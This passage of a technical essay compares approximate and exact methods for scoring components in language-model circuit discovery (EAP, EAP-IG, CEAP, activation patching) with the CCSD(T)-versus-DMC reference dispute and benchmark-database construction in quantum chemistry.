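$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta, \qquad \delta = e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}},$$

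where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A program can get this term from one extra gradient-like calculation without writing out the whole matrix. The method relies on this term making up most of the error, with only a smaller remainder from the higher terms. That isn't true of the S-shaped curve, where the correction raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059, because the slope at $a = 6$ gives little sign of how steep the curve becomes later.

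### Averaging gradients along a path

Another option is to measure the slope at several points between the two activations. For a single activation, the exact effect equals the distance moved times the average slope along the way:

$$M(e_{\text{corr}}) - M(e_{\text{clean}}) = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \int_0^1 M'\big(e_{\text{clean}} + t\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})\big)\, dt.$$

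Divide the path from 6 to 0 into five equal steps and take the slope of $\sigma$ in the middle of each.

| $a$ | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.122 | 0.229 |

The average slope is 0.083. Multiplied by the distance of 6, it gives 0.498, which matches the exact effect to three decimal places.

Hanna and colleagues used this idea, called integrated gradients, to build EAP-IG, which scores a connection from $u$ to $v$ as

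$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors representing the two prompts' words, and $L$ is the output measure with its sign reversed. The paper uses $m = 5$, which takes about five times as long as EAP. The formula uses the slope at one end of each step instead of the middle. On the S-shaped curve it would give 0.349, because it leaves out the steepest point, at $a = 0$.

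EAP-IG also works with output measures that EAP can't handle, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched network's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would score every connection as zero. EAP-IG uses gradients from blends of the two prompts, where the divergence is not at its minimum.

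But blending the prompts also changes the quantity being estimated. Exact patching changes one connection and leaves the rest of the network on the clean prompt, while EAP-IG moves everything towards the corrupted prompt together, so the same few runs give estimates for every connection. Suppose the output is the product $y_1 y_2$, and both factors are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching $y_1$ alone lowers the output by 1. EAP gets this right, because the slope with respect to $y_1$ is $y_2 = 1$. With EAP-IG, $y_2$ also shrinks along the path, so the estimate approaches 0.5 as the number of steps grows. Using more steps can't fix this error, although it does fix the one on the S-shaped curve.

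This difference may help explain the mixed results that Hanna and colleagues found when they compared both methods with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores, higher than EAP's. But their average error was barely smaller than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all connections was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG did better among the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a circuit, and its circuits were generally at least as faithful as EAP's.

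A variant by Samuel Marks and colleagues blends activations instead of prompts, one part of a layer at a time. This should come closer to exact patching, but the number of runs grows with the depth of the network, and Hanna and colleagues found its circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts. On the S-shaped curve, this average gives 0.757, about 1.5 times the true effect. Yet EAP-IG beat this method on only one of the six tasks they tested, so a method can estimate individual effects badly and still find a good circuit.

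### Weighting gradients by how far the activation moves

EAP-IG gives every step along the path equal weight. But as the prompt moves evenly from corrupted to clean, an activation inside the network may hardly change during one step and jump during the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, therefore weight each gradient by the activation's movement during that step. Let $a^k$ be the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient at that point. The two scoring rules are then

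$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad I_{\text{Cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right).$$

The second is called conductance, and CEAP is the method that uses it to score connections.

Wu and colleagues show why the weights matter with an example whose output is the sum of two branches. As the input $x$ moves from 0 to 3, an activation $y_1$ in the first branch changes unevenly, and the output doesn't respond at all to the largest change in $y_1$.

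| Range of $x$ | Movement of $y_1$ | Slope of output with respect to $y_1$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

This branch changes the output by 2/3. In the second branch, $y_2$ moves steadily by 3 with a constant slope of 1/3, which changes the output by 1, so the second branch has the larger effect. Integrated gradients multiplies the total movement of $y_1$, 5/3, by its average slope, 2/3, which gives 10/9. For $y_2$ it gives 1, so it ranks the branches in the wrong order. (Wu and colleagues print both scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the order.) Conductance gives the true values, 2/3 and 1.

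They prove that conductance ranks branches correctly for any output of the form $F = \sum_b f_b(y_b)$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $y_b$ involves only that branch, so

$$I_{\text{Cond}}(y_b) = \int \nabla f_b \cdot dy_b = f_b(\text{end}) - f_b(\text{start}).$$

Patching the branch would cause exactly this change. Transformer components add their outputs together, so sums are a natural case to study, but later layers combine those outputs in other ways. For the product $y_1 y_2$, conductance also gives 0.5, while exact patching gives 1.

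Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four language models and found that its circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's, though they were often more stable when the sample of prompts changed. They suggest that CEAP's advantage is lost when a researcher patches everything outside the circuit, because the activations then no longer follow the path assumed in calculating the scores. CEAP takes about as long as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, but Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both methods, forty times as many as Hanna and colleagues.

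The table lists the methods. The last column gives their estimates for the S-shaped curve, assuming $a$ moves evenly along the path.

| Method | Information it uses | Passes per pair of prompts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (EAP) | Gradient at the clean prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.015 |
| Second-order correction | Also curvature at the clean prompt | One extra gradient-like calculation | 0.059 |
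| AtP\*'s attention repair | Exact attention weights, then the gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.498 (attention scores only) |
| Two-point average | Gradients at both prompts | 2 forward, 2 backward | 0.757 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | Gradients along the path | About 5 forward, 5 backward | 0.349 |
| CEAP, 200 steps | Gradients and movements along the path | About 200 forward, 200 backward | 0.501 |
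| Activation patching | A new run for each connection | About 65,000 forward in GPT-2 small | 0.498 |

As with density functionals, using more information usually takes more computing time and doesn't guarantee a better answer. The methods would rank differently for the product, where attribution patching is exact and both EAP-IG and CEAP are off by about half. These methods also have a weakness that the chemists' ladder doesn't, because EAP-IG and CEAP estimate a slightly different quantity from activation patching whenever components interact, while all density functionals estimate the same energy.

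### What exact patching leaves out

Even an exact score for each component doesn't show what a group of components does, partly because some components have backups. Mueller and colleagues call it preemption when one component starts to contribute only after a researcher disables another.

Two small examples show how much individual and joint effects can differ. In both, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

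| Output | Effect of patching $y_1$ | Effect of patching $y_2$ | Effect of patching both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of $y_1$ and $y_2$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Product $y_1 y_2$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, either component can do the job alone, so both score zero even though the output needs at least one of them. In the second row, the output needs both components, so adding their scores counts the same loss twice. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes both patterns, in which the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects, and notes that exact patching of single components misses them.

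When researchers build a circuit from individual scores, they test its faithfulness by patching everything outside it at once, which is a joint intervention on thousands of connections. If two components back each other up, each may score zero on its own, and a circuit that leaves both out for that reason will fail. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the effect of patching a set includes interactions among its members as well as each member's separate contribution. Individual scores don't include those interactions, so they may not predict the effect of patching the whole set.

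The circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from exact scores are consistent with this. On the Mary and John task, these circuits quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. But on a task where the network must name the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, and the exact scores didn't lead to one. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may be fully faithful because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which aims to improve estimates of individual effects, likewise warns that accurate estimates don't imply a faithful circuit.

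Exact scores also depend on the choice of corrupted input. A component with the same activation on both prompts always gets a score of zero, whatever it does. In the Mary and John task, the two prompts are identical up to the second "John". GPT-2's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so its activations at the earlier words are the same in both runs. Patching them has no effect, even though the network couldn't answer "Mary" without processing the name. Replacing "Mary" in the corrupted prompt would change some of these activations, so patching them could affect the answer.

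Other replacement values have problems too. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that zeros may lie far outside an activation's normal range, and so break the network even when the component is unimportant. Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the word vectors, and found that the circuit in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise. Each choice of replacement exactly measures a slightly different quantity, so a score means little without a description of the replacement.

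### Methods that answer other questions

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs don't belong on this ladder, because they don't estimate the effect of patching a component. Making them more accurate wouldn't bring their results closer to the exact patching score.

A probe could be perfectly accurate on a component whose patching effect is zero. Mueller and colleagues classify probes as a way to find candidates, which researchers must then test by intervening.

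Sparse autoencoders let researchers treat features, instead of neurons, as the network's components. Any of the methods above can score these features, and Marks and colleagues did so with their variant of integrated gradients. The choice between neurons and features is therefore separate from the choice between exact and approximate scores. It is more like a chemist's choice of which molecule to study than the choice of a functional.

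Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study one of Anthropic's Claude models. They replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute, fixed the attention weights at their values for the prompt, and calculated how much each feature contributed directly to each later one. Fixing the attention weights makes these contributions simple to calculate, but they describe the substitute rather than the original model. To find out whether the original works the same way, a researcher has to intervene on it and compare the results.

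## Reference methods in quantum chemistry, and what happened when two disagreed

Chemists rank density functionals by how closely they match reference values, so a ranking is only as reliable as those values. For most molecules, the reference values come from slower, more accurate approximations. The two that chemists trust most for weakly bound molecules are CCSD(T), often called the gold standard of quantum chemistry, and diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC). The two methods had mostly agreed on small molecules, but in 2021 chemists found that they differed by more than 7 kcal/mol for one large complex. Chemists still haven't fully explained the difference.

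### The coupled-cluster series

CCSD(T) belongs to a series of methods called coupled cluster theory. They all start from a single placement of the electrons, $\Phi_0$, usually the one from Hartree-Fock theory, and mix in placements where some electrons have moved to higher orbitals:

$$\Psi = e^{T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \cdots}\,\Phi_0.$$

$T_1$ moves one electron, $T_2$ moves two together, and so on, and the computer has to find the weights for each. If the sum runs up to the total number of electrons, the answer is exact within the chosen orbitals. The exponential makes it reasonable to stop much earlier. Expanding $e^{T_2}$ gives $1 + T_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}T_2^2 + \cdots$, and the squared term covers four electrons moving as two independent pairs, so $T_4$ only has to add what four electrons do jointly.

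CCSD includes single and double moves, and CCSDT also includes triple moves. A letter in brackets stands for moves that the method estimates in one step, using perturbation theory, instead of solving for them fully. CCSD(T) adds an estimate of the triple moves to CCSD, and CCSDT(Q) adds an estimate of the quadruple moves to CCSDT.

According to *Another Angle on Benchmarking Noncovalent Interactions* (Fishman, Lesiuk and colleagues, 2025), computing time grows with the seventh power of system size for CCSD(T), the eighth for CCSDT and the ninth for CCSDT(Q). Doubling the size of a molecule therefore multiplies the time by 128, 256 and 512 respectively, compared with 8 for the faster density functionals. In *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026), the largest calculation on 32 supercomputer nodes took 134 hours for CCSDT and another 461 for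 the quadruples.

### Removing the error from a finite set of orbitals

To reduce the error from a finite set of orbitals, chemists use standard sets of increasing size, numbered $X = 2, 3, 4, 5$, and extrapolate to an infinitely large one, the complete basis set limit. The correlation energy approaches its limit roughly as

$$E_X = E_\infty + A X^{-3}.$$

Calculations with two sets, $X$ and $Y$, give two equations, and eliminating the unknown $A$ leaves

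$$E_\infty = \frac{X^3 E_X - Y^3 E_Y}{X^3 - Y^3}.$$

Suppose correlation contributes −9.0 kcal/mol to the attraction between two molecules with $X = 3$ and −9.5 with $X = 4$. The formula gives −9.86 for the limit. The Hartree-Fock part of the energy converges faster, and chemists often use the value from their largest basis set without extrapolating.

The energy of interest here is the interaction energy, which is the energy of a complex minus the energies of its separate molecules. A negative value means that the molecules attract each other. Finite orbital sets make this attraction look too strong, because each molecule in the complex can use its neighbour's orbitals to lower its own energy, which a molecule on its own can't do. The usual remedy, the counterpoise correction, gives each separate molecule the absent neighbour's orbitals too.

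Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*, explain that the uncorrected and corrected values typically lie on either side of the limit. They report the midpoint, with an error bar based on the distance between the two values. For a pair of acetic acid molecules (a dimer), CCSD(T) gives −19.49 ± 0.05 kcal/mol. This error bar covers only the choice of orbitals and isn't statistical.

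Molecules of a hundred atoms need another approximation. Electrons far apart hardly affect each other, so local versions of CCSD(T) treat distant pairs more crudely and drop the least important orbitals. Chemists then tighten the cut-offs step by step and use the last change to estimate the remaining error. That estimate can be too small. For one series of stacked molecules, Fishman and colleagues found that the last tightening changed the energy by 0.3 kJ/mol per ring, when the result was still 0.6 away from full CCSD(T). (One kcal is 4.184 kJ.)

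### Estimating the error of the reference itself

None of this covers the error from stopping at CCSD(T), which a chemist can estimate by carrying the series further and seeing how much the answer changes. The ladder of density functionals doesn't allow this check, because the next rung may be worse and no sequence of existing functionals leads to the exact one. For the acetic acid dimer, Lambie and colleagues compared three approximate corrections for what CCSD(T) leaves out and got 0.12, −0.01 and 0.055 kcal/mol. These are small relative to the interaction energy of about −19.5 kcal/mol, so CCSD(T) is evidently close to the end of the series here.

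But one further step isn't always enough. CCSD(T) leaves out part of the effect of triples, which usually weakens the attraction, and all of the effect of quadruples, which strengthens it. *Water clusters beyond valence CCSD(T)* (2026) attributes much of the method's success to these two omissions cancelling each other. CCSDT corrects only the first omission, so it can be less accurate than CCSD(T) despite taking longer. In *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories*, adding quadruples undid about 60% of the change from full triples in two aromatic dimers (pairs of flat, ring-shaped molecules), and all of it or slightly more in five dimers of chain-shaped molecules.

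Experiments can provide a check from outside the theory. The Active Thermochemical Tables, for example, link measured reaction energies in a large network and give the molecular energies that fit them best. This check is only partly independent of theory, since the network also includes high-level calculations, and it mostly covers small molecules. Experiments are much harder to use for large, weakly bound complexes, because the calculation describes rigid molecules in empty space at absolute zero, while a laboratory measurement includes the effects of heat and often of a solvent. Chemists have to subtract these effects using further approximations.

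### How diffusion Monte Carlo works

DMC reaches the lowest-energy state by a different route. It starts from a trial state $\Psi_T$ and applies

$$\Psi = \lim_{\tau \to \infty} e^{-\tau(\hat{H} - E_T)}\,\Psi_T,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the energy operator from the Schrödinger equation and $E_T$ is a constant. The trial state is a mixture of states with different energies. As $\tau$ grows, a part with energy $E_n$ shrinks relative to the lowest-energy part by a factor $e^{-\tau(E_n - E_0)}$, until only the lowest is left.

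The computer does this with a population of walkers, each a list of positions for all the electrons. Walkers move at random, multiply where the energy is low and disappear where it is high. The statistical error of the result falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as much computing.

A population of walkers can't be negative, but the wave function of several electrons is positive for some arrangements and negative for others. Chemists therefore fix the boundaries between these regions, called nodes, before the run starts, and forbid walkers to cross them. With the right nodes the energy would be exact, but in practice the nodes come from DFT or Hartree-Fock theory, and the resulting fixed-node error is the hardest part of DMC to control. Some of this error cancels when a chemist subtracts the energies of the separate molecules from that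 of the complex.

CCSD(T) cuts off a series of electron excitations, while DMC fixes in advance the nodes where the wavefunction is zero. Because neither method makes the other's approximation, they are unlikely to agree by having the same error, though it is possible.

### The disagreement of 2021

In *Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods*, Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues (2021) ran both methods on nine dimers of 22 to 24 atoms and eight complexes of 48 to 132 atoms. To avoid exaggerating any disagreement, they measured the gap between the nearest ends of the two error bars. They called two results inconsistent only if this gap exceeded 0.6 kcal/mol, roughly the thermal energy at room temperature.

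All nine dimers passed, with gaps of 0.1 or less, and so did five of the large complexes. The three large complexes that failed were a stack of two coronene molecules (flat sheets of seven carbon rings), a pair of DNA bases on a larger carbon sheet, and a buckyball (a cage of 60 carbon atoms) inside a carbon ring.

| Complex | Atoms | CCSD(T) | DMC | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene dimer, shifted stack | 24 | −2.67 ± 0.07 | −2.38 ± 0.12 | 0.1 |
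| Three phenylalanine residues | 87 | −25.4 ± 0.2 | −26.5 ± 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Coronene dimer | 72 | −20.6 ± 0.6 | −18.1 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| DNA base pair on carbon sheet | 101 | −28.7 ± 1.0 | −24.2 ± 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Buckyball in ring | 132 | −41.7 ± 1.7 | −31.1 ± 1.4 | 7.6 |

Size alone doesn't explain where the two methods disagree, because they agree on the phenylalanine complex, which is larger than the coronene dimer. For the buckyball, their central values differ by 10.6 kcal/mol. If everything else that affects binding stayed the same, that difference would change the predicted binding constant at room temperature by a factor of about 60 million.

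The disagreement also affects the choice of density functional. Al-Hamdani and colleagues tested PBE0 with two corrections for dispersion, the weak attraction between separate molecules. PBE0 was on average within 1.1 kcal/mol of CCSD(T) with the D4 correction, and within 1.5 kcal/mol of DMC with the MBD correction. A chemist with only one reference would have chosen D4 if it was CCSD(T) and MBD if it was DMC.

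### The case against the estimated triples

The 2021 CCSD(T) values came from a local version of the method, so the local approximation was an obvious possible cause of the gap. In *Understanding discrepancies in noncovalent interaction energies from wavefunction theories for large molecules*, Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2025) recalculated the coronene dimer without that approximation and with a different kind of orbital set. The calculation took about 100,000 processor hours and gave −21.1 ± 0.5 kcal/mol, in line with the earlier −20.6. Two other local versions had given −20.9 and −20.0. So neither the local approximation nor the orbitals could account for the gap.

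All four calculations included the same estimate of the triples, however, and Schäfer and colleagues argue that this estimate is at fault. In a molecule whose electrons shift easily, other electrons partly screen the repulsion between any two. The (T) estimate leaves out a term that describes this screening, so it makes the attraction too strong. The error increases the more easily the electrons move, and in a metal, where they move freely, the (T) energy grows without limit.

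Their modified method, CCSD(cT), puts the missing term back. It gives −19.3 ± 0.5 kcal/mol for the coronene dimer, and its error bar overlaps DMC's. The buckyball complex was too large for CCSD(cT), so they estimated the correction from a trend in smaller complexes and got −36.9 ± 2.3 kcal/mol. This estimate closes nearly half of the original 10.6 kcal/mol gap between the central values and leaves 2.1 kcal/mol between its error bar and DMC's. (Their preprint, *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* (2024), gave −35.6 ± 2.0 kcal/mol for the same complex.)

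The argument for CCSD(cT) is weakest on the quadruples. Schäfer and colleagues showed that CCSD(cT) closely reproduces the triples energy of full CCSDT for interactions between small molecules. But CCSDT isn't exact either, and CCSD(T) is often closer to the exact answer because the errors from its incomplete triples and missing quadruples cancel. They acknowledge this but argue that the cancellation fails in large molecules with easily shifted electrons. By their figures, (T) exceeds (cT) by about 20% in the benzene dimer and 30% in the coronene dimer, which they consider too much for the quadruples to offset. They didn't calculate the quadruples for the large complexes, so this part of the argument remained a conjecture.

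### Extrapolating from smaller stacks

Nobody can run CCSDT(Q) on the buckyball complex. Going by the ninth-power scaling, it would take about 120,000 times as long as for a naphthalene dimer, which has 36 atoms. Fishman and colleagues instead studied how the error grows, using stacked pairs of acenes, which are molecules made of one to six carbon rings in a row. They found that the correlation part of the interaction energy rises almost linearly with the number of rings. The slope can be compared across methods, and the two smallest stacks are small enough for CCSDT(Q).

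With a small orbital set, including full triples weakened the attraction by 0.75 kJ/mol per ring, and adding quadruples strengthened it by 0.40, so the net error of CCSD(T) was 0.35 kJ/mol per ring. Extrapolating this to the buckyball complex in three ways gave estimated errors of about 4, 5.6 and 7.9 kJ/mol, the last including a correction for the small orbital set. The largest is 4.5% of the interaction energy, while the gap between CCSD(T) and DMC is 44 kJ/mol, or 25%.

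*Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems* (Fishman, Martin and Boese, August 2026) used the same approach for the coronene dimer. Its values, converted to kcal/mol, show how the choice of stopping point affects the comparison with DMC.

| Method | Interaction energy of coronene dimer |
|---|---|
| CCSD(T) | −20.7 ± 0.2 |
| CCSDT (estimated) | −18.9 ± 0.4 |
| CCSDT(Q) (estimated) | −19.9 ± 0.3 |
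| DMC, from 2021 | −18.1 ± 0.8 |

Going from CCSD(T) to CCSDT moves the result far enough toward DMC to suggest that DMC was right, but adding the quadruples reverses about half of that change. On these numbers, the error of CCSD(T) accounts for roughly a third of its gap to DMC. The paper tentatively attributes the rest to fixed-node error.

This evidence is indirect too. The higher values for coronene are estimates scaled from a six-ring acene stack, whose own values come from stacks of one and two rings. Schäfer and colleagues propose that a cancellation breaks down only in larger stacks, and a straight line fitted to small ones would miss that. The direct CCSDT(Q) results for the two aromatic dimers count somewhat against a breakdown, since the quadruples offset about the same share of the triples in both, but both dimers are far smaller than the buckyball complex. *Predicting molecular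 crystal stability to experimental accuracy* (2026) found gaps of more than 10 kJ/mol between DMC and CCSD(T) for crystals of naphthalene and anthracene, considered the same two arguments, and drew no firm conclusion.

### Better nodes settle half of the dispute

Part of the disagreement also appears in much smaller molecules. Shi, Della Pia and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic discrepancies between reference methods for non-covalent interactions within the S66 dataset*, ran DMC on a standard set of 66 dimers. The average gap to CCSD(T) was only 0.21 kcal/mol, but the gaps followed a pattern. DMC gave stronger attraction than CCSD(T) for dimers held together by hydrogen bonds and weaker attraction for those held together by dispersion. The largest gap, 0.8 kcal/mol, was for the acetic acid dimer, which has 64 electrons, compared with 672 in the buckyball complex.

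At that size, chemists could test the approximations one by one. Lambie and colleagues did this for the acetic acid dimer and found that none of the coupled-cluster approximations they tested changed the result by more than about 0.1 kcal/mol. They then improved the nodes in DMC with backflow, which shifts each electron's position in the trial state according to where the others are. This changed the DMC energy from −20.13 ± 0.06 to −19.65 ± 0.14 kcal/mol, close to their best comparable coupled-cluster value of −19.52, so the original DMC result for this dimer had been wrong.

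The improved calculation took 2.9 million core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), while standard DMC took 0.42 million. Finding suitable settings took another 1.2 million. Al-Hamdani and colleagues had used about 1.7 million core-hours for both methods in their study, equivalent to running a 28-core computer for seven years.

Nakano, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo*, found a faster way to improve the nodes by adjusting at most a few hundred parameters. In one example it took only 2.2 times as long as standard DMC, so they could test 12 dimers. For the six with hydrogen bonds, the average gap to CCSD(T) fell from 0.43 to 0.18 kcal/mol. For methylamine, where the two methods had already agreed, the gap grew slightly.

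For the six dimers held together by dispersion, the better nodes changed the interaction energy by about 0.1 kcal/mol or less, and the gap remained. This makes it less likely that the nodes explain the coronene result, but doesn't rule that out, because the adjustment was limited and the largest of the 12 dimers is much smaller than a pair of coronene molecules. Nakano and colleagues call the origin of the remaining gap an open question.

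### Why small molecules gave so little warning

In all nine of Al-Hamdani's original tests on small dimers, CCSD(T) gives a stronger attraction than DMC. The differences were small enough to pass the tests, averaging 0.2 kcal/mol, but their shared direction hinted at a systematic difference. If they were independent and equally likely to go either way, all nine would have the same sign only once in 256 times. Schäfer and colleagues later repeated the CCSD(T) calculations with much smaller uncertainties and confirmed a systematic difference of about 0.3 kcal/mol.

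Small dimers have small interaction energies, so a gap below the 1 kcal/mol target can still be a substantial fraction of the energy. The central values differ by 0.29 kcal/mol for the benzene dimer, or 11% of the CCSD(T) energy, and by 2.5 kcal/mol for the coronene dimer, or 12%. Much of the proportional disagreement was therefore already present in small dimers and became noticeable as the energies grew. But for the buckyball complex, the proportion roughly doubles to 25%.

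Comparing CCSD(T) with DMC, which has different sources of error, revealed a problem that more calculations with either method alone would have missed. Different local versions of CCSD(T) agreed on the coronene dimer because they shared the (T) estimate, and two DMC studies with different programs agreed because both took their nodes from simpler theories. The comparison couldn't show which method was wrong, so chemists had to improve each one separately and see which result changed. For hydrogen bonds, the DMC results changed to agree with CCSD(T). For large stacked molecules, coupled cluster results have moved part of the way towards DMC, and no reference value for the buckyball complex is yet reliable to within several kcal/mol.

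## How quantum chemists build benchmark databases

A density functional gives an energy without a useful bound on its error. Chemists therefore test functionals on molecules whose energies they know, and publish those molecules with their reference values as benchmark databases. Liang and Head-Gordon ranked 29 functionals on GSCDB137, the newest large database.

### A test on the sceptics' own molecules

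In the 1980s most quantum chemists distrusted DFT because it wasn't accurate enough for molecules and, unlike coupled cluster theory, offered no step-by-step route to the exact answer. John Pople, one of their leaders, judged methods by a standard known as a model chemistry. A chemist specifies the whole calculation in advance, including the approximation and the set of orbitals, and then applies it unchanged to every molecule. The calculated energy must change smoothly as atoms move, and the energy of two molecules far apart must equal the sum of their separate energies. The method's errors on known molecules then give a fair idea of its errors on others, because nobody has adjusted it from case to case.

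Pople's group also compiled measured energies of small molecules, such as the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms, in test collections named Gaussian-1 and Gaussian-2 (G1 and G2). In 1991 Axel Becke presented results for 55 of these molecules. Adding a gradient correction to LDA cut the average error from 36.2 to 3.7 kcal/mol.

Several of the people involved tell the story in *The rocky path of DFT into chemistry*, by Nordholm, Baerends and colleagues (2026), though they disagree on whether the 55 molecules came from G1 or G2. Peter Gill, then a postdoc with Pople, recalls that Pople suspected "skullduggery". They built Becke's method into their own program, got the same results, and switched their research to DFT. Within months Pople was recommending it to groups in Cambridge and Houston. Andreas Savin stresses that Becke had used Pople's own data. The speed of DFT also attracted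 chemists who wanted to study larger molecules.

The test showed that the method worked, but not why. Evert Jan Baerends later compared the method's values for the exchange-correlation part of the bond energy with nearly exact ones for four two-atom molecules. Becke's values were off by 5 to 9 kcal/mol, more than the method's average error in the whole bond energy, so errors elsewhere in the calculation must have partly cancelled these. Baerends knows of no physical reason for the cancellation. When he raised such doubts with Becke, Becke replied that it mattered far more that things worked.

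### From 55 molecules to 8,377 entries

Few laboratory reactions break molecules into single atoms. In *A look at the density functional theory zoo with the advanced GMTKN55*, Goerigk, Hansen and colleagues (2017) warn that accuracy for the energies needed to do this, called atomisation energies, doesn't guarantee accuracy for ordinary reactions. Some of the errors grew when Rodney Bartlett's group combined 140 atomisation energies into 11,247 reaction energies, although chemists usually expect errors in the reactants and products to cancel.

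After 2000, chemists built sets for particular problems, such as barriers or weak attractions, and then gathered the sets into databases.

| Database | Year | Sets | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| S22 (weakly bound pairs) | 2006 | 1 | 22 |
| GMTKN30 | 2011 | 30 | 841 |
| GMTKN55 | 2017 | 55 | 1,505 |
| MGCDB84 | 2017 | 84 | about 5,000 |
| GSCDB137 | 2025 | 137 | 8,377 |

Over the same period they replaced most experimental references with calculated ones, which need no correction for heat or vibration. Calculated references can also be wrong. For one family of barriers, GMTKN30 took its references from a method called CBS-QB3. A 2015 comparison with better calculations found that CBS-QB3 had an average error of 2.1 kcal/mol, larger than the errors of the double hybrids being tested. The ranking of functionals changed significantly with the better references.

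### Merging, replacing and removing entries

Liang and Head-Gordon built GSCDB137 mainly from GMTKN55 and MGCDB84, which overlap. If one version of a set was more accurate, they kept it. If two sets tested the same thing, they kept the smaller when they thought it representative and the larger otherwise. For amino acid shapes, for example, they kept a set of 80 entries and dropped one of 519. They also deleted reactions whose products are the same as their reactants, since any functional correctly gives these an energy of zero.

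Liang and Head-Gordon then updated the reference values. MGCDB84's energies for pairs of rare-gas atoms came from a simple model that becomes inaccurate at short distances. They replaced those energies with CCSDT(Q) values for seven of the pairs and CCSD(T) values for the other three. They discarded at least seven whole sets because the references weren't accurate enough. Whenever they removed entries from a set, they added the new count to its name to distinguish it from the original, so C60ISO became C60ISO7.

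Molecules prone to spin contamination needed a separate check, because reference methods can fail on them as well. The check had three steps:

1. Run each molecule with the hybrid ωB97X-V and test whether the calculation has settled on the lowest-energy solution. If it hasn't, mark the molecule as difficult.
2. Use a second method to find out whether the mixing of spin states is an artefact or a real sign that one placement of the electrons can't describe the molecule.
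3. If it is real, keep the molecule only if its reference comes from experiment, from a version of CCSD(T) that allows for different spins, or from something more accurate than CCSD(T).

GMTKN55 and MGCDB84 had no transition metals, although many catalysts contain them, so Liang and Head-Gordon added nine sets that do. They also added five sets on how molecules respond to electric fields and one on vibrations. They expressed all of these properties through energies. A molecule's dipole moment $\mu$, for instance, measures how unevenly its charge is distributed, and it follows from the energies in two weak, opposite fields:

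$$\mu \approx -\frac{E(F) - E(-F)}{2F}.$$

They used $F = 10^{-4}$ in atomic units. In this form, a dipole moment is an energy difference like the other entries, so designers can use it to train new functionals. The numerical step introduces its own error, and Liang and Head-Gordon dropped any vibration where that error exceeded 5 cm⁻¹ or a quarter of the functional's error.

### Fixing how the methods are run

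A functional's error also depends on the calculation's settings. Liang and Head-Gordon used one large set of orbitals for most entries and listed the exceptions. For one system with an excited helium atom, using a different set changed ωB97M-V's error from −10.7 to +3.0 kcal/mol.

Double hybrids are especially sensitive to the frozen core, a shortcut that saves time by leaving an atom's innermost electrons out of the correlation calculation. The double hybrid ωB97M(2) was fitted with the frozen core, and its average error on one set of alkanes rises from 0.18 to 6.24 kcal/mol without it. On a set of complexes with positive ions, however, using the frozen core raises the error from 1.23 to 8.15 kcal/mol, because the program freezes too many electrons in potassium.

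Liang and Head-Gordon therefore switched off the frozen core for ωB97M(2) wherever it was clearly inadequate. This is sensible for a user, but it departs from Pople's standard because the recipe now varies from set to set. This option wasn't available for the other double hybrid, revDSD-PBEP86-D4, whose own frozen-core rules were hard to automate, so they ran it without a frozen core on all but two sets. Its thermochemistry error is about 25% above that of ωB97M(2) on GMTKN55 and about double on GSCDB137. They attribute most of the difference to spin contamination, but say the frozen core also contributed significantly.

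### Combining errors of different sizes

To rank functionals overall, chemists have to combine errors from sets with very different energies. The usual score for GMTKN55, called WTMAD-2, is

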